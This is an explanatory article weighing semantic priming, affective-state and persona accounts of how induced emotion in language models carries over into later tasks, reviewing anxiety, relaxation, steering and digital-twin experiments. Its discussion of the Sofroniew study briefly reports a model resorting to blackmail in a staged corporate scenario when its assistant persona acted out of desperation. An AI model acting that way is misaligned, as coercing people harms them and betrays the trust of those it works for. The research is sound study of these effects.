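# Semantic priming or affective state: explaining why induced emotion in language models spills over into later tasks

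## What emotional spillover is and what could cause it

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Emotional spillover is a change in how a model handles a task, caused by an unrelated emotional episode earlier in the conversation. Psychologists have studied the human equivalent for decades, but the work on language models is only a few years old, and researchers disagree about what causes the change.

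Suppose a user asks a model for a first-person story about a driver who loses control on an icy bridge, and the model writes a vivid one. The user then asks how likely an investment in a restaurant chain is to lose money over five years. The model answers 38 percent, but it answers 30 percent when asked in a fresh conversation. The story contains no information about restaurants, so something other than evidence raised the estimate. The story is the induction, the usual term for whatever an experimenter uses to produce an emotion before the later task.

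Semantic priming could cause spillover without any emotional process. Processing one concept makes related concepts easier or more likely to use for a while, much as someone who has just read "doctor" recognizes "nurse" sooner. An accident story is full of damage and loss, and some of its vocabulary, such as "crash", is also used in finance. Ideas of failure would therefore already be active when the model reads the restaurant question, and they would raise the number it gives.

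The story may instead have put the model into an affective state, meaning a condition with positive or negative value that affects many kinds of processing at once and outlasts its cause. This definition covers only what the state does and leaves open whether the model feels anything. If the model is in such a state, the higher estimate would be one of several effects. The story might also change what the model picks out of a long document, or how many options it weighs before recommending one.

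The model may also be staying in character. A model always writes as some character, which researchers call a persona, and here it has just written four paragraphs as a shaken driver. A shaken driver would probably give a gloomy answer to a question about money, and a system built to continue text plausibly may keep writing as the driver. The character could also be the model's default assistant. If the assistant has remarked on how upsetting the story was to write, the model may keep writing as an upset assistant to stay consistent.

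Any of these processes could produce the 38 percent figure, alone or in combination. Carryover also occurs with behaviors unrelated to emotion. One test in *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) held a question fixed and varied what the model had done just before. If the model had just refused a request or been sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear), it tended to do the same again. A shift after a frightening story is therefore weak evidence of anything like fear until researchers rule out simple repetition.

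Emotional spillover does not appear in every experiment. Several experiments have found that GPT models answer differently after anxious text. But *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) found no significant effect of induced emotion on average in a classic gambling task, where players learn from wins and losses which choices are better. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, did find systematic changes in small models' choices in strategic games, though the changes were often unstable and did not always match what people would do.

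### Incidental and integral emotion

Psychologists classify the emotions present during a decision by where they come from. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014), a review of 35 years of research, gives the example of a person choosing between investments. Fear of losing the money is integral emotion because it arises from the decision itself, while fear about a speech the person has to give is incidental emotion because it has nothing to do with the choice. Lerner and colleagues treat integral emotion as a defensible input to a decision, since fear of a loss may reflect something real about the investment. It can still mislead, as when someone afraid of flying drives instead, which carries a much higher risk of death. Incidental emotion lacks that justification, but it still carries over from one situation to the next, typically without the person's awareness.

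Spillover involves incidental emotion. The restaurant case follows an early human demonstration by Tversky and Johnson (1981), in *Affect and the Perception of Risk*. People who had read a graphic, newspaper-style account of one stranger's death judged unrelated misfortunes, such as bankruptcy and divorce, to be more common. Later work suggests that unpleasant emotions do not all make judgments more pessimistic. In studies that Lerner and her co-authors review, fearful people were pessimistic about future events, while angry people were optimistic. A replication with 780 online participants, *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (2025), supported the theory behind this contrast for optimism about risk in general but not for risk preference.

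Incidental emotion is harder to distinguish from integral emotion in a language model than in a person. A person who hears a sad song on the way to a budget meeting knows that the song has nothing to do with the budget. A model receives a story about an accident and a question about an investment as one continuous document, and in most documents the earlier passages do bear on the later ones. A user who asks for a disaster story and then for a risk estimate might even be hinting at the answer they want. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) sketches a case in which a prompt tells a model to be afraid. The model reasons that a gamble has the better expected value, notes that the user wants it to show fear, and declines the gamble. This is closer to following an instruction than to spillover. To study spillover, an experimenter has to make the two tasks seem unrelated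 to each other, both to the model and to a human reader.

### Knowing about fear and being afraid

A person who reads the word "fear" in a crossword understands it well enough to supply synonyms such as "dread" and "panic" and to say what a frightened man is likely to do next. For a moment she may also be a little quicker to think of "danger", which is semantic priming. But when she does her accounts afterwards, she does them just as she would have if she had never seen the word.

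Fear changes much more than a person's vocabulary. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) describe how attention narrows toward the threat, threat-related decisions speed up, memory favors emotionally charged material and the body prepares to act. The two psychologists treat these changes as part of the emotion rather than its after-effects. The changes last longer than a reflex and fade as the situation resolves. Someone running from a dog can undergo all of them without having the word or concept of fear in mind.

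A novelist falls somewhere between the two. To write a terrified character well, she has to work out in detail how terror affects a person's choices, and then have the character make those choices. She may not be afraid herself. A language model is in roughly the same position, according to the persona account.

Researchers disagree over this distinction. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) identified internal representations of 171 emotion concepts, such as "calm" and "desperate", in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Strengthening or weakening some of these representations changed the model's behavior, including how often it resorted to blackmail in a staged corporate scenario. The researchers use the term "functional emotions" and make no claim about whether the model feels anything. Goldenberg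 and Gross reply that the team found semantic representations of emotions, not the emotional states themselves. They argue that the model has learned what desperation is and uses that knowledge to choose words, as it would use any other feature of the context.

Both sides are asking a functional question, which *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) uses to mean a question about what causal role a state plays rather than what it feels like. On that question, the evidence falls between the crossword solver and the frightened person. A representation that alters whether a model commits blackmail does more than a word in a puzzle. But even a dramatic change in output is not yet the sustained reorganization of attention, speed and readiness to respond that Goldenberg and Gross say would persuade them.

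### What a language model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the next token well across a huge body of mostly human writing. Sofroniew and his co-authors point out that emotion enters at this stage because frustrated and satisfied customers write different sentences, so a model that represents a customer's mood will predict those sentences better. Further training then teaches the model to write as one character, a helpful assistant. The weights stay fixed when people use the finished model. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

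The model can draw only on what it learned in training and on its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this window as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. The icy bridge can affect the model's answer to the restaurant question because it is still in the window when the question arrives.

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes new values from the list and adds them to it. This running total is the residual stream, and the numbers in it are activations. Many concepts correspond to directions in the space of possible activations, so a researcher can measure how far the activations at a given word point in the direction for a concept such as "afraid".

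Attention is the mechanism that connects one position to another. In each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the current token's query *q* with each earlier token's key *k*. The current position then receives a weighted sum of the earlier tokens' values, *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …, where the weights *a* add up to one and each grows with the match between *q* and the corresponding *k*. When the model is about to write its percentage, it can draw on "guardrail" and "restaurant" in varying proportions.

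This bears on one of Goldenberg and Gross's objections. They note that every pass through the network has the same fixed structure and conclude that nothing in it narrows the way a frightened person's attention does. The structure is indeed fixed, but the proportions are not: they depend on the text. Whether an emotional passage makes them narrower is something a researcher could measure. (Attention in a model is only a loose analogue of attention in a person, so the measurement would not settle the matter alone.)

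The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again. In ordinary use, the words determine everything in the cache, so running the same words through the same model again produces the same cache, apart from rounding. This is true whether the model wrote the accident story itself or a user pasted it into the model's side of the conversation.

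Activation steering breaks that link between words and cache because it leaves the prompt unchanged. Researchers typically compute a steering direction by averaging the activations for many passages that express an emotion, then subtracting the average for passages that express other emotions or none. They add this direction to the residual stream while the model runs, changing an activation *h* to *h* + α*v*, where *v* is now the emotion direction and α sets the strength. Tak and colleagues found that prompting and steering affect a model's written reasoning differently. A prompt about fear tends to produce neutral reflection on what fear would call for, which they label "thinking about emotion", while steering gives the reasoning itself an emotional tone, which they label "emotional thinking".

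Steering alters the keys and values as the model computes them, so two conversations can have identical words but different caches. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) use this to separate a text channel, the influence carried by the visible words, from a hidden-state channel, the further influence carried only by the stored activations behind those words. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) edits the stored values directly, which can create a cache that no text could have produced.

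### Where a state would have to be

If the user closes the conversation about the bridge and opens a new one about restaurants, the accident normally has no effect on the new one. The weights did not change, and the new context window is empty. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless, so developers' programs have to send the entire conversation again with every message. The earlier replies in it need not have come from Claude. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, likewise describes each text generation request as independent. Anthropic is testing an option that keeps a conversation on its servers between messages, but the stored copy expires five minutes after the last request and can only be used to continue that same conversation.

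Products with a memory feature are the exception. *ZifaMem* (2026), for example, is a memory system for companion chatbots that maintains emotional continuity across many exchanges. Only a stored record persists between exchanges, and the system makes it available to the model later.

So any "state" that links the accident to the restaurants has to be in the text of the conversation or in the activations the model stores as it processes that text. In most models, these stored activations are the KV cache. Some hybrid models also keep a recurrent memory, a compact summary that they update as they process text. *LatentPort* (2026) reports that passing this memory from one model to another transfers useful information beyond what the KV cache carries.

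A state stored this way might not resemble a human mood. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a signal in Claude that would represent the assistant's emotion at every word and did not find one, though they acknowledge that their methods could have missed it. The representations they studied tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next words. They suggest that the model may instead use attention to retrieve earlier emotion when it becomes relevant. Such retrieval would still fit the functional definition of an affective state if its effects were broad and outlasted their cause, because the definition does not require the state to be active at every moment.

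### Why the choice of explanation matters

A bank might have a language model alternate between answering distressed customers and assessing loan applications in one long conversation. If the distress spills over by semantic priming, it should most affect questions close in meaning to the customers' troubles, and an application full of figures may be unaffected. An affective state would be a bigger problem, because it could bias assessments that share no vocabulary with the complaints. If the model is merely staying in character, telling it to write the assessment as a different person might be enough to prevent the spillover. Starting a new conversation for each application works in every case, but an agent halfway through a week of work cannot always discard its history.

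The choice of explanation also determines which descriptions of the model are accurate. Calling a chatbot "anxious" because its risk estimates rose attributes an affective state to it. If priming raised the estimates, that description is wrong, and "its answers drifted toward the topic of danger" would be better. On the persona account, "anxious" is true of a character, as "melancholy" is true of Hamlet, but a character's emotions can still lead to harm. Sofroniew and colleagues warn against dismissing emotion representations as "just" character simulation, since a model does its work by playing the assistant. In their scenario, the model wrote a blackmail email when the assistant it was playing acted out of desperation.

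## Anxiety and relaxation experiments with GPT models

Research on emotional spillover in language models began with two studies of GPT models that OpenAI has since replaced. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias* (2023), Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write about things that made it anxious and then gave it unrelated tasks. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 accounts of traumatic events, sometimes followed by a relaxation exercise, and then had it fill in an anxiety questionnaire. Three researchers worked on both studies.

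### Anxious texts and biased answers

For the induction in the 2023 study, Coda-Forno and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a short text about something that made it anxious, something that made it happy or, as a neutral comparison, something it knew. In the published anxious texts, a narrator worries about public speaking, job interviews and crowded rooms, and describes sweating palms and a racing heart. The neutral texts resemble encyclopedia entries on subjects like Antarctica, mammoths and the Great Wall of China.

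GPT-3.5 then answered questions from an established test of social bias with one of these texts in its context window. One question describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book an Uber outside a Walmart, and asks which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The description does not indicate which, so the correct answer is that there is not enough information, and answering "the grandfather" counts as biased. Other questions concerned gender, nationality, socioeconomic status, and race and ethnicity.

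GPT-3.5 gave more biased answers after anxious texts than after neutral ones. The logistic regression coefficient was 0.35, which means the odds of a biased answer rose by about 42 percent (*e*^0.35 ≈ 1.42). Happy texts raised the odds by about 13 percent (a coefficient of 0.12). The researchers also checked whether the emotional texts had just made GPT-3.5 careless. They asked versions of the questions that state the answer, for example that the grandson was the uncomfortable one, and kept the cases that GPT-3.5 got right. When they removed that information, GPT-3.5 still switched to the stereotype more often after anxious texts.

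An anxious state could explain why the anxious texts had a larger effect on bias than the happy texts, but not why the happy texts had any effect. The persona account can explain both. The anxious texts have a human narrator, as the happy ones presumably do, and GPT-3.5 may have kept answering as an ordinary person who makes ordinary assumptions. Semantic priming is also possible. Many of the anxious texts are about discomfort, and the Uber question is about who was "not comfortable". With the idea of discomfort already active, a model may be more likely to name somebody instead of answering that it cannot tell.

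In another experiment, Coda-Forno and colleagues varied the strength of the induction in ten steps, from very happy and relaxed to very anxious, with three texts at each step. Stronger anxiety inductions led to much higher scores on an anxiety questionnaire (a correlation of 0.78) and to somewhat more bias (0.35). The questionnaire score correlated with bias at 0.31.

These three numbers allow a rough check on the affective-state account. If the anxious texts influenced bias only through whatever the questionnaire measures, the correlation between induction strength and bias should be about 0.78 × 0.31, or 0.24. The actual correlation is 0.35, which suggests that the texts also affected bias by some other route. But the gap is small, and with thirty texts and an imprecise questionnaire, it could be due to chance.

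The 2023 study also included a two-armed bandit, a game of repeated choices between two options with unknown payouts. After anxious texts, GPT-3.5 explored more (it chose the option that had paid best so far on fewer turns) and earned less than after happy texts.

### Twelve models and a condition with no text

Coda-Forno and colleagues revised the paper in 2024 and renamed it *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*. Neither the new title nor the new abstract mentions exploration, probably because the aim had changed. They had first tested one model on several tasks, but in the revision they examined how far the questionnaire and bias results hold across many models. Later work also gives reason for caution about exploration, since in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, anger made some models try fewer options early in a gambling game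 and others try more.

In the revision, the researchers gave twelve models a psychiatric questionnaire, the State-Trait Inventory for Cognitive and Somatic Anxiety (STICSA), and kept the six that answered it consistently. This screening matters because a model can favor the first answer option, and its "anxiety score" then depends on the order of the options. All six models scored higher after anxious texts than after neutral ones.

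The researchers then returned to social bias. The first version had compared emotional texts with neutral ones, and the revision also compared both with no text. Relative to no text, anxious texts raised biased answers by 0.62 and neutral texts by 0.71. A higher questionnaire score had a small additional effect of 0.08.

If these coefficients are on the same scale as those in the first version, a model that gives biased answers 30 percent of the time with no text would give them about 44 percent of the time after an anxious text and 47 percent after a neutral one. The neutral text, a paragraph about mammoths, therefore increases bias at least as much as the anxious text. Neither an anxious state nor the priming of anxious concepts can explain the neutral text's effect. The model may have continued in the confident manner of the paragraph it had just written, when the correct answer to the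 next question was that nobody can know. The extra text may also distract the model from the details of the question.

The regression controls for the questionnaire score, so the coefficient of 0.62 for anxious texts covers their effects other than making the model report more anxiety. Those effects could include priming by words such as "worry" and "dread". If such priming were strong, the coefficient for anxious texts should be well above the one for neutral texts, but it is slightly below it.

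The questionnaire score is therefore the only part of the regression that suggests an effect of emotion. Its coefficient of 0.08 means each one-unit rise in the score multiplies the odds of a biased answer by about 1.08. The size of the overall effect depends on the unit and on how much the texts change the score, so the coefficient is not directly comparable with 0.62 or 0.71. The result fits the affective-state account, on which a model in a more anxious state should both report more anxiety and answer with more bias. It fits semantic priming just as well, because a text with more anxious content would raise both measures without any state connecting them. The researchers could choose which text a model saw but could not set its score independently of the text, so the regression results don't favor either account.

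GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, both scored higher on the anxiety questionnaire after anxious texts, but their scores showed no relation to their bias. This may also help explain why the two versions of the paper differ. In the first version, GPT-3.5 was clearly more biased after anxious texts than after neutral ones. If other models lack that difference, including them in the analysis will shrink it.

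Together, the two versions support a narrower conclusion than their titles suggest. Text placed before a question can change how often a model relies on a stereotype, and anxious text did this more than neutral text in GPT-3.5. There is only weak evidence that anxiety itself makes models in general more biased.

### Trauma narratives and GPT-4

Ben-Zion and colleagues cite the link between anxiety and bias as a reason to look for ways to calm GPT-4, although GPT-4 was one of the two models in which Coda-Forno and colleagues found no such link. They ran their experiments between November 2023 and March 2024, using the state part of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI), which measures how anxious a person feels at the moment. Its twenty statements, such as "I am tense", are each scored from one to four, so totals run from 20 to 80. In people, a score of 45 or more indicates high anxiety.

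GPT-4 scored 30.8 on average when given only the questionnaire and its instructions. The average rose to 67.8 when the researchers placed a first-person trauma narrative of about 300 words before the statements. They used five narratives: a car accident, an ambush, a natural disaster, an attack by a stranger and a military experience from a text used to train psychologists. When a relaxation exercise of similar length followed the narrative, the average was 44.4.

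The averages conceal large differences between texts:

| Narrative | No exercise | Chatbot exercise | Body exercise | Generic exercise | Sunset exercise | Winter exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 61.6 | 34 | 37 | 34 | 47 | 49 |
| Ambush | 65.0 | 37 | 37 | 38 | 44 | 53 |
| Disaster | 71.4 | 31 | 41 | 40 | 53 | 53 |
| Attack by a stranger | 63.6 | 31 | 36 | 38 | 46 | 45 |
| Military | 77.2 | 45 | 56 | 67 | 70 | 70 |
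| Average | 67.8 | 35.6 | 41.4 | 43.4 | 52.0 | 54.0 |

(The published average for the sunset exercise is 47.6, but its five scores average 52.0. Correcting this moves the overall average after relaxation from 44.4 to 45.3, which makes no difference to the argument.)

After the narrative about an attack by a stranger, the exercise written for chatbots brought GPT-4's anxiety score back to its starting level. After the military narrative, the two nature scenes lowered the score by only seven points. Each score after an exercise comes from a single run of the questionnaire, so small differences mean little. However, the contrast between the chatbot exercise and the nature scenes appears in every row of the table.

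The procedure limits what any of these scores can show. The researchers sent each of the twenty statements in a separate request that began with the full narrative. GPT-4 therefore read about the ambush and rated "I am tense", then read the same narrative again in a new request, without its earlier answer, before rating "I am worried". Every statement was about emotion and came directly after the emotional text or with only the relaxation exercise in between.

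The experiment therefore did not test spillover, because a first-person account of an ambush is relevant to whether "I" am tense. The instructions asked GPT-4 to answer according to its current state, but the only "I" in the preceding text was the narrator of the ambush. A model that answered as the narrator would score high without being in any state of its own. Ben-Zion and colleagues hypothesized that relaxation texts could reduce biases that depend on the model's state, but they measured only questionnaire scores and left effects on later tasks, such as medical decisions, to future research.

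Ben-Zion and colleagues also call their use of the word "anxiety" metaphorical, say that they do not mean to anthropomorphize the model, and note that language models cannot experience emotions in a human way. In Marketplace's *AI chatbots mimic human anxiety, study finds* (2025), Ben-Zion tells a general audience that chatbots have no emotions but can simulate a person's responses because they learned from human data. The University of Zurich's press release, *ChatGPT on the Couch?*, was less careful, announcing that the models "respond to therapy" as humans do. Even the paper describes GPT-4 as "negatively affected" by emotional text, with fluctuations in "its anxiety state". Such wording implies an affective state, at least in the functional sense.

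### Why relaxation texts lower the score

Something in the content of the relaxation exercises must matter, because extra text alone is not enough to explain their effect. The simplest explanation would be dilution, in which an exercise's 300 words move the narrative further from the statement and make it a smaller share of what the model can attend to. Ben-Zion and colleagues tested this by replacing the exercise with a passage of similar length from a vacuum cleaner manual, which had little effect on the score.

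The exercises may have worked as a counter-prime, making ideas of calm more active and calm answers more likely. The questionnaire is highly susceptible to this. Its statements include "I feel calm", "I feel at ease" and "I am relaxed, at ease", according to the English wording in *How disentangled sense of agency and sense of ownership can interact*, a study of stress that used a Chinese version. Ben-Zion and colleagues adapted their exercises from a mindfulness program for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder, and exercises of that kind invite the reader to become calm and relaxed. A model that has just processed such an invitation could agree with "I am relaxed" without any change of state.

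Ten of the twenty statements describe positive feelings, as *Impact of COVID-19 on Mental Health of Chinese Residents* notes, and agreeing with those lowers the anxiety score. If the positive and negative statements contributed equally to the 67.8 points after a narrative, the positive ones would account for 33.9. If GPT-4 then agreed fully with all ten after the relaxation exercise, they would contribute their minimum of 10 points, a fall of 23.9. Ben-Zion and colleagues report a fall of 23.4, so the entire benefit of relaxation could come from GPT-4 agreeing that it was calm and at ease, while its answers about fear and worry stayed the same. The researchers have made their data public, so this is easy to check.

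The ranking of the exercises gives the counter-prime account some support. The body exercise, which directs attention to one's own physical sensations, lowered scores more than the sunset and winter scenes did. A text about the reader's own condition is closer in meaning to "I feel calm" than a description of a landscape is. The chatbot exercise may have worked for a different reason. GPT-4 wrote it to suit chatbots, so it may have led the model to answer as a chatbot instead of as the soldier narrating the story.

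Regulation would be a larger claim. In a person, a breathing exercise lowers anxiety itself, which in turn affects things like attention and sleep. If relaxation texts regulated an affective state in GPT-4, they should also reverse any effects the trauma narratives had on tasks that never mention feelings. Ben-Zion and colleagues did not test such tasks, so their results are not evidence for or against regulation. The military narrative's effect was hard to reverse, but this does not help decide between the accounts. That narrative produced the highest score before relaxation, and any of these accounts would predict that a stronger induction is harder to reverse.

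Scrambling the relaxation exercises would help separate the effect of their vocabulary from the effect of their meaning, since a scrambled text keeps the words but loses the meaning they have together. If the scrambled version lowered the anxiety score as much as the original did, the vocabulary would explain the effect. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control in a related setting, where a model stuck in a loop over a broken tool receives a supportive message. The study tests whether the message changes how the model gets out of the loop, which is a better outcome measure than whether the model describes itself as calm.

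Ben-Zion and colleagues suggest that developers insert relaxation texts into therapy chatbots' conversations as a cheap alternative to further training. If the texts regulate an affective state, they could make the chatbot's later advice more reliable. If they only prime calm words, the chatbot will report less anxiety, but its advice may not improve.

### Questionnaires as a check on the induction

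Psychologists who induce a mood usually check that it worked by asking participants how they feel before the main task. Questionnaire scores can serve a similar purpose with language models, but they are weaker evidence. A person can understand a sad film and still report feeling fine, whereas a model's rating is based entirely on the text and may reflect only its understanding of that text.

*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* used such a check on six fairly small models. The models imagined scenes of happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety without naming the emotion, then rated the emotion on two scales: valence, from −1 (very unpleasant) to 1 (very pleasant), and arousal, from 0 (calm) to 1 (highly activated). On average, ratings for happiness were furthest from the neutral point (valence 0, arousal 0.5), at a distance of 0.85, followed by anger at 0.76,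 anxiety at 0.72 and sadness at 0.52. The gambling experiments that followed left out two models whose ratings for anger and sadness overlapped.

This use of the check is sensible, because there is little point in looking for separate effects of anger and sadness on a model's later choices if it cannot tell an angry scene from a sad one. But the models that passed did not, on average, gamble significantly differently after the emotional scenes. GPT-4 and Claude-1 had shown a similar pattern in the bias experiments. A clear change in self-rating is therefore poor evidence that anything else about the model has changed.

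The scores also depend on how the experimenter presents the questionnaire. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) gave psychiatric questionnaires to ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, sometimes one item at a time and sometimes whole. In one comparison, ChatGPT scored at the top of the scale on single items and near the bottom on the complete questionnaire. Grok's scores often fell as well, while Gemini's anxiety scores stayed high. ChatGPT and Grok had explicitly recognized the questionnaires, which may explain their low scores, since a model that recognizes an anxiety test can give the answers expected of a healthy test-taker.

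If a model's anxiety score disappears when the model sees the whole questionnaire at once, the score is at least partly a response to the format, since human anxiety would not disappear for that reason. This matters for the figure of 67.8 because GPT-4 saw only single items. Ben-Zion and colleagues randomized the order of the answer options and tried rephrased statements, which guards against some effects of wording, but neither precaution would show how GPT-4 would have answered if it had seen the whole questionnaire.

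### Results on newer models

The questionnaire findings have held up reasonably well. Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues induced seven emotional states, including fear, sadness and stress, in six models, among them GPT-4o and several versions of Meta's Llama. TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026) summarizes the results, which were published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to WBRZ's *Scientists say AI mimicking emotions could be a low-risk way* (2026), most of the models rated the induced emotions higher on a scale from zero to 100. Mindfulness strategies such as a breathing exercise lowered the ratings again. Like Ben-Zion and colleagues, the team says the models have no real emotions and base their answers on patterns learned in training.

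Wekenborg and colleagues also tested the models on a task other than self-rating. After a sadness induction, the models tended to complete sentences more negatively, a pattern familiar from research on depression. This shift toward the emotional tone of the induction is called mood congruence. It shows that the sad text influenced a different task, which the GPT-4 experiments never showed. Semantic priming predicts this result, since completing a sentence means choosing words and sad words were already active.

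On tasks with right and wrong answers, however, *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that putting a single emotional sentence before the question barely changed accuracy in most cases. The questions covered mathematics, medicine, reading comprehension and other subjects, and the three models tested were all newer than GPT-4 (Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2). Stronger wording, such as "I am extremely afraid" instead of "I am afraid", made only a modest difference on medical questions. Sentences written by human volunteers had much the same effect as sentences written by a language model, so artificial-sounding prompts alone don't explain the weak results.

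This is not a failed replication of the earlier work, because both the induction and the tasks differed. One sentence is a far weaker induction than 300 words about an ambush, and it expressed the user's feelings, whereas Coda-Forno and colleagues had the model write about its own. A change of mood or vocabulary is also much less likely to alter the answer to an arithmetic problem than the answer to a question about a grandfather and a phone that leaves out the deciding fact. Zhao and colleagues found the most variable effects in questions about social situations, which resemble the bias test more closely than arithmetic does.

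## How far the effect reaches from its source

An angry remark is closer in meaning to a question about how somebody will react to an insult than to an arithmetic problem. If the remark changes answers to the question but not to the arithmetic problem, semantic priming is an obvious explanation. An affective state should also influence tasks unrelated to its cause.

If priming explains the spillover, the story about the icy bridge should raise a model's estimate of road deaths a lot and its estimate of restaurant failures less, but leave its opinion of a proposed company logo unchanged. A gloomy state could lower its opinion of the logo too. Researchers can therefore measure how steeply the effect falls off between near outcomes, which are closely related in meaning to the induction, and distant outcomes, which are only loosely related.

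Johnson and Tversky's *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), which used newspaper-style accounts of deaths, is the classic human example. An account of a fatal stabbing raised people's estimates of homicide no more than their estimates of unrelated risks such as natural hazards. A happy story lowered estimates for all risks by a comparable amount. Johnson and Tversky had expected a larger effect on risks similar to the one in the story. A bad mood can explain why people who read about a stabbing gave higher estimates of flood deaths, which activated ideas of knives and murder can't easily explain.

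### Broad concepts and selective moods

An effect that spreads to every topic could still come from priming if the activated concept is broad enough. Stabbings, floods and divorces are all misfortunes, so a story that activates the general idea of misfortune might equally raise estimates of how likely each one is, without inducing a mood.

A steep fall-off is ambiguous too, because human moods affect some tasks much more than others. Lin and colleagues reviewed human research on six emotions in seven economic games and listed a weak effect or none for 19 of the 42 combinations. They relied on theory where direct evidence was thin, so the exact count means little. They listed an effect of sadness in only two of the games. A researcher who tested sad people only on the other five might wrongly conclude that they were not sad.

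The choice of distant task therefore matters a great deal. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), researchers strengthened emotion directions in a model that processes images as well as text. This changed the model's choice between "safe" and "dangerous" for a picture of a person, but its judgment of the person's gender, a more distant task, stayed largely the same. The unchanged judgment is weak evidence about whether the model was in a fear-like state, because a frightened human can also tell a man from a woman.

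### People and their digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, measured near and distant outcomes in both people and language models. A digital twin is a model whose prompt contains one person's answers to more than 500 questions and instructions to answer as that person would, so everything it writes is explicitly in character. The experiment involved 1,000 people and their twins. Some wrote about a time they had felt grateful or, for comparison, about their morning routine. Others wrote about a time they had lacked control or a time they had been in control.

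All of them then answered three sets of questions on seven-point scales. In the gratitude experiment, the manipulation check measured how grateful, thankful and appreciative they felt. The near outcome was elevation, which includes feeling uplifted or optimistic about humanity, and the distant outcome was concern for people harmed by tariffs. In the control experiment, the manipulation check measured how much they felt in control of their lives. The near outcome was mental fatigue, and the distant outcome was a desire for predictability, such as preferring familiar places.

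In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, Fan (2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, playing 100 people from the same dataset. The table shows how far the emotional writing moved average scores relative to the comparison writing. Positive numbers are shifts in the direction the induction should produce.

| Induction | Outcome | People (Peng and colleagues) | Twins (Peng and colleagues) | Llama personas (Fan) |
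|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | Check: feeling grateful | 0.81 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Gratitude | Near: elevation | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Gratitude | Distant: concern about tariffs | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Lack of control | Check: feeling less in control | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Lack of control | Near: fatigue | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Lack of control | Distant: desire for predictability | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

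The twins overreacted on both manipulation checks. Writing about a lack of control changed their ratings about three times as much as it changed people's. On the distant outcome the order reversed: people wanted more predictability after writing about a lack of control, while the twins' shift of 0.05 was not statistically reliable. Gratitude did not make people more concerned about the victims of tariffs, and the twins' increase of 0.24 narrowly missed significance. (The paper's text describes the effect on fatigue as stronger in people, but its own averages show the opposite.)

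The human results are a reason not to read too much into the shape of the gradient. In people, the effect of gratitude fell from 0.81 on the check to nothing on the distant outcome, while the effect of lacking control was nearly as large on the distant outcome as on the check. If both writing tasks put people into an emotional state, as psychologists generally assume, such a state can produce either a steep gradient or almost none.

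The near outcomes are also poor tests of spillover. Most of the fatigue questions ask about the writing task itself, for instance whether recalling the event was pleasant. Somebody who has just described losing control can truthfully answer that it was unpleasant without any feeling carrying over into an unrelated task. The elevation questions ask about current feelings, much as the manipulation check does, and the models answered them after the check in the same response. A model that has just rated itself six for "grateful" may choose a high number for "feeling uplifted" just to be consistent.

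That leaves only the two distant outcomes as real tests of spillover, and neither Peng and colleagues' twins nor Fan's personas shifted reliably on them. But in Fan's gratitude experiment, the personas already averaged 6.49 out of seven for concern about tariffs after describing a morning routine, so gratitude had almost no room to raise the score.

### Leaving out the writing task

Fan mainly wanted to know whether activation steering could replace the writing task. Fan derived a direction for gratitude from 249 texts about gratitude and 257 about morning routines, all written by the original human participants. Llama then answered the questions without writing first, while Fan steered three of its middle layers in that direction. Fan did the same for lack of control.

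Skipping the writing could itself affect the answers, so Fan also included a no-injection baseline, in which Llama received the same shortened prompt with nothing added to its activations. The difference between this baseline and the original comparison writing shows the effect of removing the writing task alone.

| Outcome | Comparison writing | No writing, no injection | Emotional writing |
|---|---|---|---|
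| Elevation | 3.12 | 3.51 | 3.70 |
| Concern about tariffs | 6.49 | 6.07 | 6.51 |
| Fatigue | 2.21 | 2.65 | 2.64 |
| Desire for predictability | 5.38 | 5.29 | 5.50 |

Omitting the writing raised elevation by 0.39, two-thirds of the apparent effect of gratitude, and raised fatigue as much as writing about a lack of control did. The comparison texts were evidently not neutral. A model that has just described brushing its teeth may report feeling less uplifted than it otherwise would, which would make the gratitude text look more powerful than it is. Coda-Forno and colleagues had a similar problem when they added a condition with no text to their bias experiment.

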